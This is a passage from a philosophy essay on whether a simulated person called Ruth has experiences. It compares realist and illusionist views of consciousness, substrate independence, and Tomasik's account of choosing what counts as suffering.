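and the chance that she has experiences rises to about 49%. Hours of moving conversation could bring this to 50% but never above it. What she says is evidence that the program works, and it leaves the doubt about whether a working program feels anything exactly where it was.

Commenters also disagreed about whether we have better evidence that other people have qualia than that Ruth does. One claimed that the evidence is exactly the same, since in both cases they say they have qualia. Others replied that we also know that other people are made of the same stuff as we are. That is extra evidence, since a neighbour resembles you in every respect that might matter, while Ruth resembles you only in some. But it is little evidence against Ruth, because you have both the stuff and the organisation, so your own case can't show which is responsible for your qualia.

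### Which systems have the illusion

People often assume that realists about experience must doubt that Ruth feels anything, and that illusionists must be on her side. In fact, one can combine either view of experience with either view of computation:

| | Running the right program is enough | Running the right program is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Realist about experience | Ruth really feels pain (Chalmers) | Ruth feels nothing, though the living woman does (Searle) |
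| Illusionist | Ruth has the same illusion of felt pain as we do | Ruth lacks even the illusion |

Chalmers is as firm a realist as Strawson, but he thinks the laws of nature guarantee experience wherever the right organisation occurs. An illusionist could doubt that Ruth has the illusion, because illusionism by itself doesn't determine which systems have it. Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, describes illusionism as a general framework within which people can build specific theories, and proposes six of them. McQueen's *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory* (2018) combines illusionism with IIT. An illusionist who thought the illusion required the right causal structure in the hardware could deny that Ruth has it on Monday's ordinary computer but accept that she has it on Tuesday's, which is wired like a brain.

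Illusionists, like realists, have to deal with actors, recordings and the arguments about rocks. An actor who plays King Lear says that he is in anguish but has no internal state that represents him as being in anguish, or at least not the state that Lear would have. A language model trained on Ruth's diary might be in the same position. The simulated Ruth does have states that represent her pain, if a computer's states can represent anything at all. Frankish suggests that such representations get their content from the role they play in how the mind works. If so, Wednesday's replay of the log from Monday's run may not contain any, because the replayed states play no such role.

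They do have an easier time with unclear cases. The other two positions dfranke described both concern what it means for consciousness to be computation. The first is that computation is just physics under another name, with each tick of the laws of nature counting as a step. dfranke had no objection to this, but pointed out that any change in a brain's material would then change the computation, so this position doesn't support substrate independence. The second is that an AND gate made of transistors is equivalent, under the laws of nature themselves, to one made of neurons or of rocks in a desert, and different from an OR gate. dfranke thought such a law very improbable, because a definition that got all these cases right would be enormously long.

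That objection has some force against a realist like Chalmers, who needs a law specifying where experience occurs. An illusionist doesn't need one. If nothing new appears in nature at the boundary, the boundary can be vague without causing a problem. There may be no fact about whether a half-broken computer has the illusion, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with some hair left is bald.

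dfranke also argued that people who are sceptical about qualia should reject Bostrom's simulation argument, because it counts observers with "human-type experiences" and they don't believe this is a natural category. This is too quick. An illusionist could count everyone who has the illusion, simulated people included, and run the same calculation. But the count would be only as definite as the illusionist's account of who has it.

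### Choosing what to care about

Strawson fears that if Dennett is right, nobody has ever really suffered. Dennett denies that this follows. *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish, 2024) discusses critics who think illusionism has objectionable consequences because they take it to deny that consciousness exists. Still, if pain never has the felt quality it seems to have, it becomes less obvious what makes suffering matter, and therefore whose suffering matters.

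Brian Tomasik, who writes about these questions on the website Reducing Suffering, thinks the answer is partly up to us, because we have to choose what to count as suffering. He doesn't think there is a well-defined answer to which things suffer, in the way there is to which things have mass and how much. The choice isn't completely free, since most of us want to treat two things alike if they differ only in trivial ways.

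Tomasik turns this into a test, under which two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. He thinks Chalmers's thought experiment, in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons, supports the test equally well even if you reject Chalmers's view of consciousness, because a person who woke up with chips in her head couldn't tell the difference. By the same test, Ruth deserves as much concern as the woman she is modelled on.

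He finds some of the consequences hard to accept. For example, a program might store the position of every proton, neutron and electron in your body as a long list of numbers, and keep updating the list. This looks nothing like a mind, but he says that real particles also just follow simple rules, and that in both cases someone looking at a large enough scale can make out the pattern of a person thinking.

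Tomasik acknowledges a weakness in the test. It depends on what "you" could tell, which presupposes that someone is there who could tell anything. A doll can't tell that it isn't you either. In 2016 he added that he didn't know what should count as telling. If it means making a correct statement, a person who has lost the ability to speak would fail, and perhaps so would someone who couldn't move.

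Tomasik also discusses an example from Bostrom in which it is hard to say how many people there are. Suppose Ruth runs on a computer made of thick wires, and somebody slides a thin insulator down the middle of every wire while she is complaining about her toe. This makes two separate circuits, each carrying out the whole computation, and neither Ruth notices any change. A realist will say that there is a fact about whether the amount of pain has doubled, even if nobody can discover it. Tomasik sees no law that keeps the quantity of consciousness constant, and allows that we might reasonably change our assessment once the circuits are separate.

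A realist would object that whether Ruth is in pain doesn't depend on what the people in the office choose to count as suffering. If she is in pain and they leave her out, they have made a mistake about her. Tomasik can criticise them for treating her differently from the living woman over a difference he considers trivial. But if they have the same information about the machine as he does, and simply care more about living cells, he can't say that they have overlooked a further fact.
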